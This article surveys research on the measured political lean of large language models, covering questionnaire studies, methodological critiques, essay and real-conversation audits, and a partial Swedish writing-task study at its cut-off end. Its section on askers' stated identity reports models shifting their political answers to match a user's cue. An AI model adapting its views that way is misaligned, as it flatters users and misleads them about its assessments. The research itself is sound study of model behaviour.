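# The Measured Political Lean of Large Language Models: Left-Libertarian Findings and Disputes

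## How questionnaires placed chatbots on the libertarian left

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When researchers give them political questionnaires written for human voters, their answers usually score left of centre on economics and libertarian on social questions. Reports of this lean began shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and now cover dozens of models from several countries. Researchers still dispute whether the questionnaires measure anything stable, whether the lean shows up when people use chatbots ordinarily, and what causes it.

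### Models and questionnaires

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Researchers call a model with only this training a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. To turn it into a chatbot, developers fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts or ratings. For ChatGPT, people wrote examples of good replies and then ranked the model's own replies by quality, and OpenAI trained the model to produce replies like those ranked highly.

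The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements. Respondents must strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree with each, with no neutral option. Their answers produce two scores between -10 and +10, one on an economic axis from left to right and one on a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Negative scores on both put a person in the left-libertarian quadrant, meaning they favour economic redistribution and few restrictions on personal conduct.

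A voting advice application compares a voter's answers on policy statements with the positions of political parties. One of the best known is Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes before major elections. The parties supply their own positions, the voter marks each statement "agree", "neutral" or "disagree", and the site calculates a percentage match with every party. The result shows how close the voter is to real parties at one election, whereas the Political Compass places the voter on a scale whose zero point its makers chose.

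### ChatGPT and the German parties

For *The political ideology of conversational AI* (2023), Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte tested ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022. They used three questionnaires: the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2021 German election (38 statements), its Dutch counterpart, the StemWijzer (30), and the Political Compass Test (62). The prompts were forced-choice, meaning they allowed only the listed answers. ChatGPT often added explanations anyway, and its replies to the German and Dutch statements averaged 81 words.

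The paper's total of 630 political statements includes repeats of 130 distinct ones. The 38 German and 62 compass statements each appeared six times, once in the main run and once in each of five robustness checks, and the 30 Dutch statements appeared once.

In the main German run, ChatGPT's answers matched the Greens best, at 72.4%, then the Socialists (Die Linke) at 67.1%. The Nationalists (AfD) came last at 38.2%. To check this result, the researchers repeated the same prompts, reversed the order of the statements, added "please respond" and "thank you", negated each statement, and translated everything into Spanish.

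| Party | Main run | Same prompts again | Reverse order | Polite wording | Negated | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists | 67.1% | 63.2% | 71.1% | 73.7% | 75.0% | 71.1% |
| Social Democrats | 64.5% | 57.9% | 60.5% | 65.8% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| Greens | 72.4% | 65.8% | 71.1% | 78.9% | 75.0% | 71.1% |
| Liberals | 55.3% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 47.4% | 51.3% |
| Conservatives | 55.3% | 56.6% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 47.4% | 56.6% |
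| Nationalists | 38.2% | 44.7% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 38.2% | 39.5% |

The Greens led or shared the lead in all six runs, and the Nationalists always came last. The order of the parties in between is much less certain. Just repeating the prompts lowered the Greens' score by 6.6 points and narrowed their lead over the Nationalists from 34 points to 21. In that run the Conservatives finished 1.3 points behind the Social Democrats, a gap equal to half of one answer on the 38 statements.

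Negating the statements is the most important check, because ChatGPT often agreed with them. In the main run, it agreed with 20 of the Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements, disagreed with 5 and was neutral on 13. The Greens also agree with many of the statements, and the Conservatives with far fewer, so a respondent who agreed with all 38, whatever their content, would match the Greens at about 63% and the Conservatives at about 49%. If ChatGPT's habit of agreeing were the cause, negating the statements should have reversed the result, but it still matched the Greens at 75.0%.

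ChatGPT's answers did not consistently follow a party line. It backed higher taxes on air travel and tighter limits on rent increases, but it rejected a general motorway speed limit, which all three left-leaning parties supported. It also agreed with keeping the constitutional limit on government debt and with granting asylum only to the politically persecuted.

The Dutch result also favoured left-wing parties, but the evidence is weaker. The Greens (GroenLinks) came first at 47%, followed by the Socialists and the Social Democrats (Partij van de Arbeid) at 40% each. These figures are lower than the German ones mainly because of the scoring. The German scores fit a rule that gives half a point when one side is neutral and the other is not, whereas the Dutch scores fit a count of exact matches, and ChatGPT was neutral on 11 of the 30 statements. On that count, the Greens led by 14 matches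 to 12. On the compass, all six runs landed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

### What the vote-share comparison shows

Hartmann and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with the German electorate, and here the method fails. To get something comparable with an election result, they divided each party's agreement score by the sum of all six scores:

share of party *i* = *A*<sub>i</sub> / (*A*<sub>1</sub> + *A*<sub>2</sub> + … + *A*<sub>6</sub>)

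The six scores from the main run add up to 352.8, and the Socialists' score of 67.1 is 19.0% of that total. Their actual share of the vote, rescaled so that the six parties add up to 100%, was about 5.3%. The difference is the paper's headline gap of 13.7 percentage points in favour of the Socialists.

Most of that gap comes from the formula. Parties agree with one another on many things, so their agreement scores are fairly close together, and dividing each score by the total pulls every party towards an equal share of one sixth, or 16.7%. A model that matched all six parties equally well would put the Socialists 11.4 points above their election result, so only the remaining 2.3 points reflect ChatGPT's answers. If the Socialists had swapped scores with the Nationalists and come last, their converted share would still be 10.8%, more than five points above their election result. With the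 other scores unchanged, the excess would disappear only if ChatGPT's agreement with the Socialists fell to about 16%, far below any score in the table.

The distortion is reversed for large parties. The Social Democrats won the election with 25.7% of second votes, which decide the number of seats. ChatGPT's 64.5% agreement with them, nearly as high as with the Socialists, converts to only 18.3%, so the model appears to be biased against them. The agreement scores are sound evidence of which parties the answers resembled, but comparing them with vote shares adds nothing, and the +13.7 is not a valid measure of bias.

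### Eleven tests and 24 models

Motoki and colleagues reported a similar compass result in 2023, but they had also tested ChatGPT, so the lean could have been peculiar to one company's chatbot. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, including GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Grok and several open models. Each model took each test 10 times between December 2023 and January 2024, for a total of 2,640 tests and 96,240 questions.

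Rozado asked each question in a fresh chat so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and surrounded it with randomly chosen sentences that pressed the model to pick one of the listed answers. Many replies still came as prose, so Rozado used GPT-3.5 for stance detection, which here meant deciding which listed answer each reply matched. In a sample of 119 replies, GPT-3.5's classifications agreed with Rozado's own 93% of the time.

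On the Political Compass Test, the 24 models averaged -3.69 on the economic axis and -4.19 on the social axis, with standard deviations of 1.74 and 1.63 between models. The party-matching quizzes gave similar results. In the American edition of one quiz, the models were closer to the Democratic and Green parties than to the Republicans and Libertarians. In the British edition, they were closer to Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than to the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists. Scores changed little when chat models retook a test, with a median variation across a model's ten scores of 6.7% of the average score.

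Unlike the other ten tests, the Nolan Test classed most of the models as centrists, with no significant lean on economics and a slight one towards personal freedom (57 on a scale where 50 is neutral). Yet the World's Smallest Political Quiz, another of the eleven, classed most models as progressives, with 33 for economic freedom and 71 for personal freedom. It plots the same two quantities as the Nolan Test, after a chart that the American libertarian David Nolan drew in 1969, so the wording or scoring of the questions presumably accounts for the difference. Ten tests against one is still a strong majority, although Rozado picked most of them by their rank in Google's search results, and they are hardly independent of one another.

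On average, 11% of the chat models' replies gave no usable answer. The figure was below 1% for one version of Gemini, 31% for Claude Instant and 33% for GPT-4, mostly because Claude Instant and GPT-4 often replied that they had no political preferences. Base models failed 42% of the time, which left Rozado's results for them inconclusive. Rozado repeated each failed question up to ten times, so GPT-4's score describes what it answered under pressure. Someone who asked only once would quite often have got no position. In a repeat with a lower temperature setting, longer replies and prompts that no longer ended by pressing for an answer, the failure rate rose to 20%, but the chat models' scores hardly changed.

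### How much a compass score is worth

A score of -3.69 is hard to interpret because the makers of the compass keep its scoring weights secret. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) recovered the weights by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website and fitting a linear model to the resulting scores. The model predicted both scores almost perfectly on 50 sets held out from the fitting.

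They found that 18 statements count towards the economic score and 43 towards the social score. The remaining one, on whether a free market requires restrictions on monopolies, counts towards neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement, and the social score by 0.47 for a social statement. Three or four such changes to economic answers therefore cover the distance from 0 to -3.69. Random answering produces a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis, so it could just about produce -3.69 in a single run, but not as an average over 240 runs.

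The reconstruction also exposes faults that affect how anyone should read a single dot on the chart:

- Random answers average out at the exact centre, so a score near zero may mean moderation or may mean noise.
- A model that always picks the first option on the list ends up 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis, whatever the statements are about.
- The statements have barely changed since 2001, and nothing ties the zero point to the average voter of any country today.

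The last fault limits the finding because "left of centre" on the compass means only left of the compass's own centre. Comparing chatbots with actual parties or voters requires an instrument like the Wahl-O-Mat.

### Newer models

These scores come from models from 2022 to early 2024, which companies have since replaced. Kurtulus and Kruspe, in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the German exercise at Munich University of Applied Sciences with the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2025 federal election. They put its 38 statements to three models, 100 times each, and counted how often the answers exactly matched each party's. In German, ChatGPT agreed with the Greens on 84% of statements, with the Social Democrats on 76% and with the AfD on 26%. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, agreed most with the Social Democrats (71%), followed by the Greens (63%), and agreed with the AfD on 26%. Grok, from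 Elon Musk's company xAI, took the test only in English, where it agreed with the Greens on 66% and with the AfD on 11%.

The questionnaire was new, but some of the models were not. The study's "ChatGPT" was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was closely related to the system that Hartmann and colleagues had tested, and its Grok was a small version. The results also depended on language. In English, ChatGPT agreed less with every party, including the Greens at only 58%, but the left still ranked above the right.

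*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test of whether the lean persists. The researchers gave the compass and two similar questionnaires, 8Values and SapplyValues, to 26 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times each. The abstract places 96.3% of the models in the left-libertarian quadrant, which would fit 26 out of 27 models, but the detailed results give 96.154%, or 25 out of 26. The exception is Cohere's Command R, which was left of centre on economics but scored 0.58 on the authoritarian side. Adding the seven entries from a separate experiment on prompt wording makes the share 31 out of 33, or 93.9%.

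The error in the abstract does not change the substance of the finding. The 26 models averaged -3.69 on the economic axis and -4.32 on the social axis. Two years earlier, Rozado's averages for an almost entirely different set of models were -3.69 and -4.19. The identical economic averages are a coincidence, but the typical lean on this test had clearly not faded. Grok 4 was nearest the economic centre, at -0.44, and Grok was also the only one of the eight models in *PoliticsBench* (2026) that did not lean left.

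On the compass, "libertarian" seems to mean something closer to "culturally progressive". Sakhawat and colleagues compared the compass's social axis with SapplyValues, which scores attitudes to authority separately from cultural progressivism. Across the models, the compass axis correlated with progressivism (0.64 or 0.72, depending on how they aligned the scales) but hardly at all with authority (0.03). GPT-5, for example, scored -6.07 on the compass, which is strongly libertarian, but +1.67 on the SapplyValues authority scale, which is slightly authoritarian. In all, 21 of the 26 models fell on the authoritarian side of that scale. The "left" label was consistent across the three questionnaires, whose economic axes had correlations above 0.9.

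How far left models appear depends on how they are measured. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Barmettler gave the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, to 66 models released up to March 2026 and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. All 66 fell in one narrow region left of the parliament's average. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party, but on a map of all the answers, the models as a group were closest to two moderate parties, the Green Liberals and the Centre. Neither a model's country of origin nor its openness made a detectable difference. When Barmettler asked leading models about 48 real referendum proposals, agreement was instead highest at the centre. But *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using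 Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), which also used concrete proposals, found centre-left positions in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain.

The latest and most careful compass study is by Debevc and colleagues, who in September 2026 tested eight open models from two families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, in 14 languages. For each model they drew 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and option order, and they balanced the order of the options so that any tendency to pick the first one would cancel out. They then measured the share of statements that drew an answer on the left or libertarian side, which would be 50% by chance.

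The smallest Gemma, with about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored exactly 50% on both axes, so its place near the centre of the compass was noise. Scores rose with every step up in size, reaching 71% on economics and 70% on social questions for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, and 67% and 69% for the largest Qwen. *Large Means Left* (2025) had reported the same relation between size and lean on the Wahl-O-Mat.

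Debevc and colleagues are rightly cautious about concluding that models grow more left-wing as they grow larger. A model's position can only show if it responds consistently to the content of the statements, and small models often do not. The larger models' stronger left lean may therefore reflect more consistent answers as much as stronger opinions. Even in the largest Gemma model, close to three in ten economic answers pointed to the right.

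## Whether the answers belong to the model or to the prompt

Nearly all of these results come from prompts that present a political statement and a short list of allowed answers, without identifying who is asking. If a different prompt would produce different political answers, the score reflects the prompt as much as the model. Critics first raised this objection to an early study of ChatGPT. Researchers have since tested it by letting models decline to choose, rewording the questions, and changing the identity of the person asking.

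### ChatGPT and its simulated partisans

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, wanted a measure of bias that did not rely on the compass's own scoring. They compared a model's default answers, which it gives when nobody has told it who to be, with its answers when told to impersonate a Democrat or a Republican. They worked in four steps:

1. They gave the model the 62 compass statements in a forced-choice prompt. For each statement, the prompt asked for the model's choice, then an average Democrat's, then an average Republican's.
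2. They repeated this 100 times, shuffling the statements each time, and coded the answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).
3. For each statement and role, they drew 100 answers at random from the 100 collected, allowing repeats, and took the mean. They did this 1,000 times and averaged the results to get a "bootstrapped" mean.
4. They ran a regression across the 62 statements to see how well a simulated partisan's means predicted the default ones.

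The regression has the form

default<sub>i</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × partisan<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>

where *i* is the statement and ε<sub>i</sub> is whatever the partisan's answer fails to predict. With only one predictor, the standardised value of β<sub>1</sub> is simply the correlation between the two sets of answers.

Statement 58, for example, is that same-sex couples in stable relationships should not be barred from adopting. The default answers averaged 1.95, which means "agree" nearly every time. The simulated Democrat averaged 2.29 and the simulated Republican 1.16, so the default was closer to the Democrat (0.34 away) than to the Republican (0.79 away). The statement contributes one point to each regression, (2.29, 1.95) for the Democrat and (1.16, 1.95) for the Republican.

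Across all 62 statements, the default answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the average Democrat's and -0.12 with the average Republican's, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers asked for radical partisans instead, the correlations were 0.94 for the Democrat and -0.86 for the Republican. A respondent exactly halfway between two parties would usually correlate positively with both, because the parties agree on some statements, so Motoki and colleagues were wrong to expect an unbiased model to score zero with both. The gap between 0.96 and -0.12 is more informative than either figure's distance from zero.

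As a placebo test, the researchers had the model write 62 politically neutral statements, and its default answers to these correlated strongly with both parties' answers. They also checked the result for Brazil and Britain. The default answers had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a simulated supporter of Lula, Brazil's left-wing president, and 0.98 with those of a simulated Labour supporter. The correlations with supporters of Bolsonaro and of the Conservatives were more clearly negative than the correlation with the average Republican.

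The last check partly failed. Motoki and colleagues had the model answer as members of six professions whose politics are known from surveys and similar data. Simulated economists, professors and government employees resembled the simulated Democrat, as expected. Simulated journalists did too, at 0.94, although American journalists most often call themselves "middle of the road". Simulated businessmen were only slightly closer to the Republican, and simulated members of the military were closer to the Democrat, although veterans and serving personnel lean Republican. The researchers took these mismatches as further evidence of a Democratic bias. The mismatches are also evidence that the model impersonates people badly, and the main result depends on its impersonations.

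### The objections of Narayanan, Kapoor and Fraser

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised Motoki and colleagues' study in August 2023, in the AI Snake Oil article *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* They pointed out that the researchers had tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, instead of ChatGPT. The researchers had chosen it because OpenAI described ChatGPT as part of the same GPT-3.5 series.

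Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that the prompt was so restrictive that the model never declined to answer. When they simply asked ChatGPT for its opinion on the 62 statements, GPT-4 declined to give one on 52, answered 5 directly, and gave a view on the other 5 after disclaiming personal opinions. GPT-3.5, which most people were using, declined on 33 and answered 24 directly. With a multiple-choice prompt, both models answered directly about 80% of the time.

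Their third objection is that the model itself supplied the Democratic and Republican answers, although survey data on real partisans existed. Some of the simulated answers look wrong. On whether the rich are too highly taxed, the simulated Democrat averaged 1.50 and the simulated Republican 1.06, so the Democrat was more inclined to agree. Running the prompt 100 times reduces random variation but can't correct an error the model makes every time.

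Colin Fraser found a more damaging problem, which he described in a Twitter thread quoted in Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*. He ran the study's prompt on ChatGPT and got the same Democratic result, so the choice of model probably mattered little. But when he named the Republican before the Democrat, ChatGPT mostly agreed with the Republican. It agreed with whichever party came first 81% of the time.

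The study's safeguards could not have detected this problem. The researchers shuffled the statements, but their prompt always named the Democrat first. The placebo test could not reveal the problem either, because both parties give much the same answers to neutral statements, whichever is named first. Fraser's test makes the original 0.96 weak evidence of a lean, though it was informal and used a different model, so it does not prove that party order produced that number. The study's compass scores for the default answers are less vulnerable to this problem because they do not depend on what the model attributed to either party.

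*Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025), a later study by the same team, comes closest to a reply. It replaced the simulated partisans with real survey respondents.

Most of these objections do not apply to the other early studies. Hartmann and colleagues tested ChatGPT itself, and neither they nor Rozado relied on simulated partisans, but the objection to forced choice does apply to both of their studies. Narayanan and Kapoor had a related worry about a study by Feng and colleagues. Its software discarded replies without a clear stance, which may have hidden refusals.

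### What happens without the pressure to choose

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues tested the forced-choice objection. They found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass test to language models, 10 of which used forced-choice prompts. They then gave the test's 62 statements and answer options to ten models without instructing them to choose.

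Four of the ten models, including three versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, never picked an option, and the remaining GPT model did so once. Two versions of a small Mistral model picked one most often, 76% and 71% of the time. The researchers read 100 of the replies that picked no option. Of these, 95 stressed that the model could not hold an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only 6 were outright refusals.

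Röttger and colleagues tried four increasingly forceful instructions to get models to choose an option, ending with a threat that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 chose an option at least 81% of the time under each instruction, while GPT-4 almost never did. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor got direct answers from GPT-4 about 80% of the time with a multiple-choice prompt, and Rozado got usable answers about two-thirds of the time. So whether GPT-4 has a compass score at all depends on its version and the wording of the prompt.

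For the two models that answered most readily, Röttger and colleagues tried ten wordings of the opening question, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". These small changes moved both models about three points across the compass:

| Model | One wording (economic, social) | Another wording (economic, social) | Statements with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | -3.6, -5.2 | -6.0, -3.5 | 14 of 62 |
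| GPT-3.5 | -1.5, -1.9 | -3.2, -4.4 | 23 of 62 |

Both shifts are larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the compass website's 2020 chart, but all 20 scores stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

The researchers also tried open-ended prompts, which let a model answer in its own words, for example in a blog post, but still told it to take a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in the open-ended one. Neither model did the reverse on any statement. About two-thirds of the changes on economic statements moved towards the right, and most changes on social statements moved towards the libertarian side.

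Part of that shift may have little to do with politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, sorted the compass statements by direction and found that on 25 of the 35 political statements about social questions, agreeing is the conservative or authoritarian answer. A model that disagrees more often, whatever the statement, will therefore tend to look more libertarian. A habit of agreeing can't explain the left lean, because right-wing statements outnumber left-wing ones by 36 to 20 across the whole test, and a model that agreed with everything would score slightly to the right.

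### Rozado's reply

The "spinning arrow" in the title of Röttger and colleagues' paper suggests that the tests give random results. Rozado replied that the results consistently lean the same way. Scores in the 24-model survey varied little between retakes (a median of 8% with five base models included), and nearly all the tests found a left lean. Rozado accepted the complaint about forced choice as "more valid" and recommended studying open-ended answers.

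The two sets of results can be reconciled. Röttger and colleagues used one wording for all 62 statements before switching to another, so the effect of each wording built up over the whole test. Rozado picked a wording at random for each question, so the effects largely cancelled out within each test. That design should produce low variation between retakes even if individual answers are very sensitive to wording. The low variation shows that the average over many wordings is stable, but it does not show that a score from any single wording is reliable.

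Rozado is right about which way the models lean, and Röttger and colleagues are right that the wording of the prompt affects how far. Rewording moved both of their models a long way but left each in its original quadrant. A difference of two or three points between two chatbots may therefore mean nothing if the researchers used only one prompt. Repeating the test also cannot detect an error common to every prompt. Such an error could come from what the prompts imply about the person asking.

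### Telling the model who is asking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's apparent beliefs or wishes. The human ratings used in training probably encourage it, because people tend to rate agreement highly. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether sycophancy affects answers to political questionnaires by changing only the asker's stated identity.

A study in April 2026 tested six models from five developers: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. It used three instruments: the Political Compass test, 25 questions from a political quiz by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys. The survey data included answers from real Democrats and Republicans, so the study did not need simulated partisans for those questions.

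To score an answer, they measured its distance from each party's voters. When a model picks a single option on an ordered scale, the distance is the average number of steps between that option and the options the party's voters chose, rescaled so that questions can be compared. Each question then counts for the party whose voters are closer to the model's answer.

In the first round, all six models received every question with no information about the asker. They all leaned left on all three instruments, and on the full set of survey questions they were closer to Democrats 57–63% of the time. In the second round, they received the compass, the quiz and the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, with each question asked under six conditions. One condition began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another replaced "conservative Republican"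 with "progressive Democrat". The two rounds produced 30,990 responses in total.

In a follow-up on the 30 most divisive questions, the researchers first asked each model which answer the questioner wanted to hear, then asked for its own answer.

| Stated identity of the asker | Answers closer to Democrats (range over six models) | Model reports that the asker wants the Democratic answer (average) |
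|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

One sentence about the asker moved all six models from mostly Democratic to mostly Republican answers. On the compass, which the researchers scored from -2 to +2, GPT-5 went from -1.07 to +0.47 and DeepSeek-R1 from -1.26 to +0.73. Only GPT-4o stayed left of centre, at -0.50. The shifts are not random noise, since further runs of the survey questions gave nearly the same results.

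Törnberg and Schimmel also conclude, on much weaker evidence, that the default lean is itself partly sycophancy. They argue that the model responds to a bare questionnaire as if a left-leaning academic had written it, and fits its answers to that person. This would explain why the Democratic cue changed so little, since the model would already have been answering as if for a Democrat.

A ceiling effect explains the asymmetry about as well. A model that already gives the Democratic answer to three-quarters of the questions has little room to move left. Relative to the room available, the two cues had almost the same effect. Based on the midpoint of each range in the table, the Democratic cue moved answers about 58% of the way to the top of the scale, and the Republican cue moved them about 61% of the way to the bottom.

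The paper's headline ratio, eight times as much movement to the right as to the left, comes from the distance measure. This measure limits how much leftward movement it can record, because an answer further left than most Democrats' counts as a move away from Democrats. When the researchers averaged four runs, the Democratic cue did not change the overall distance from Democrats, so a ratio based on that change has no stable value.

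Among the six models, those that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right for the Republican asker, with a correlation of 0.80. Törnberg and Schimmel call this pattern the "diagnostic signature" of accommodation. With only six models, however, a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The default score is also part of both variables, since the shift is the new score minus the default. If the Republican cue brought all six models to roughly the same score, those that started further left would automatically have moved further.

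The models may also have taken the cue as a request to role-play. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can easily be read as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel concede that this probably explains some of the effect. Their best evidence that it does not explain all of it comes from two other conditions, in which the asker was a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress. Neither cue can be read as a request to role-play, but both produced a weaker form of the same pattern.

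The 75% in the bottom-line question about what the asker wants is also ambiguous. A model with no information about the asker may report the answer it would give anyway, and 75% is within the range of the models' own Democratic answers. When asked to describe the asker instead, the models named a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94% of replies, as the theory predicts. But they placed this person at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle.

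The most direct test of the theory is to replace the supposed academic with someone else. Törnberg and Schimmel did this on the 30 most divisive questions, in what they call an exploratory probe. The models' average distance from Democrats was 0.26 with no stated asker, 0.25 for a student doing civics homework, 0.29 for both "an ordinary American" and a retiree filling in a survey, and 0.72 for a conservative Republican. GPT-5 changed the most of any model when the asker was an ordinary American, going from 0.17 to 0.32, while DeepSeek-R1 moved slightly closer to Democrats. If the default lean were mainly a response to an imagined left-wing academic, the student, the ordinary American and the retiree should have removed much more of it.

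## Whether the lean appears in ordinary use

People usually ask chatbots for explanations, essays or advice, and few ask them to agree or disagree with 62 statements. Both Rozado and the critics of questionnaires want researchers to study how models respond to these ordinary requests. Researchers have analysed models' political essays, given models real users' questions and everyday writing tasks, and asked readers to judge the replies.

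### Essays and policy advice

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined four methods in a report on 20 chat models for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, and 15 short texts about each of 290 politicians, judges and journalists. Rozado then measured four things:

- whether the texts used more of the 1,000 two-word phrases most typical of Democrats in Congress ("gun violence", "minimum wage") or of the 1,000 most typical of Republicans ("illegal immigrants", "tax increases")
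- whether the recommendations were left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, as labelled by GPT-4o-mini
- whether the texts about public figures were positive, neutral or negative, again according to GPT-4o-mini
- how the models scored on three political orientation tests, including the Political Compass.

All 20 models wrote more like Democrats than Republicans and gave mostly left-leaning recommendations. They also tended to write more warmly about public figures on the left.

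The phrase count works well for comparing texts with one another. When Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets, the results correlated at 0.80 with an independent rating of the outlets' politics. The count is less reliable for judging whether a text is neutral. A model that Rozado had trained to be right-wing used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English, in which case a neutral writer would also score as leaning Democratic.

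Rozado built the combined index by converting each result into a distance from the average model and averaging the four distances, so it ranks the models without showing how far any of them is from neutral. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B ranked as the least biased, followed by Grok, while GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5 were among the most biased.

Motoki and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in their 2025 study. For each of 19 themes, they had GPT-4 write 20 short opinion essays from a general perspective, 20 from a left-wing one and 20 from a right-wing one. A separate language model scored how similar the general essays were in meaning to the left-wing and right-wing ones. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes and to the right-wing ones on 4, with 2 ties. The left lean was largest on the size of government and on offensive speech, and the right lean was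 largest on American military supremacy.

As with the team's earlier simulated partisans, the model wrote both the left-wing and right-wing essays used for comparison. If its right-wing essays were caricatures, its general ones would look left-wing. The image test gave more direct evidence of unequal treatment. ChatGPT refused to illustrate racial equality, racial disparities and the acceptance of transgender people from a right-wing perspective, but refused no theme from a left-wing one.

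### Real users' questions

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025, revised August 2026) came closest to studying ordinary use in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They found 1,019 political conversations in a large collection of real chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then gave five newer models the user's first substantive question from each. Three judge models labelled every reply as conservative, neutral or liberal without being told which model had written it. A label counted if at least two judges agreed. The results cover the 883 conversations for which all three judges gave valid answers.

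| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | +23.5 |

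Every model leaned liberal on balance, but most replies from every model were neutral. The labels are noisy, since the judges' agreement averaged only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also wrongly says that the judges came from laboratories with no model in the comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral supplied the judges, and each also had a model in the comparison. Mistral's model was still rated the most liberal, so having a judge from the same laboratory doesn't seem to have protected it.

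Aldahoul and colleagues also argue that a moderate average can hide strong positions that cancel out. To test this, they put 46 policy questions from a large American election survey to more than 40 models. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Across all models and issues, however, the positions did not cancel out evenly. About half were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

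The paper's comparison of models with moderate voters therefore goes too far. Its measure of inconsistency codes each answer as +1 (conservative) or -1 (liberal) and takes the variance:

variance = 1 - (2*p* - 1)<sup>2</sup>

where *p* is the share of answers on the respondent's more usual side. The median voter's variance was 0.79, which corresponds to 73% of answers on one side. The models averaged 0.60, or about 82% on one side, almost the same as strong partisans.

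The Washington Post found a much stronger lean in June 2026, when it put political questions to six chatbots. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave the most one-sided answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives in 93% of cases. *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) reports an 80% rate of left-leaning bias for ChatGPT.

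The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between this 80% and the 12.8% for the old GPT replies. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes the Post's test as covering controversial matters. The real conversations also covered history and international relations. Users are more likely to get a slanted answer when they ask about a contested policy than when they ask an ordinary political question. Gemini's result also shows that a company's models can change, since earlier versions were at the bottom of Rozado's ranking.

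### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They combined 97 policy proposals from three voting advice applications, and 10 of their own, with 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece or a social media post. They worded each task in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable way, which made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total.

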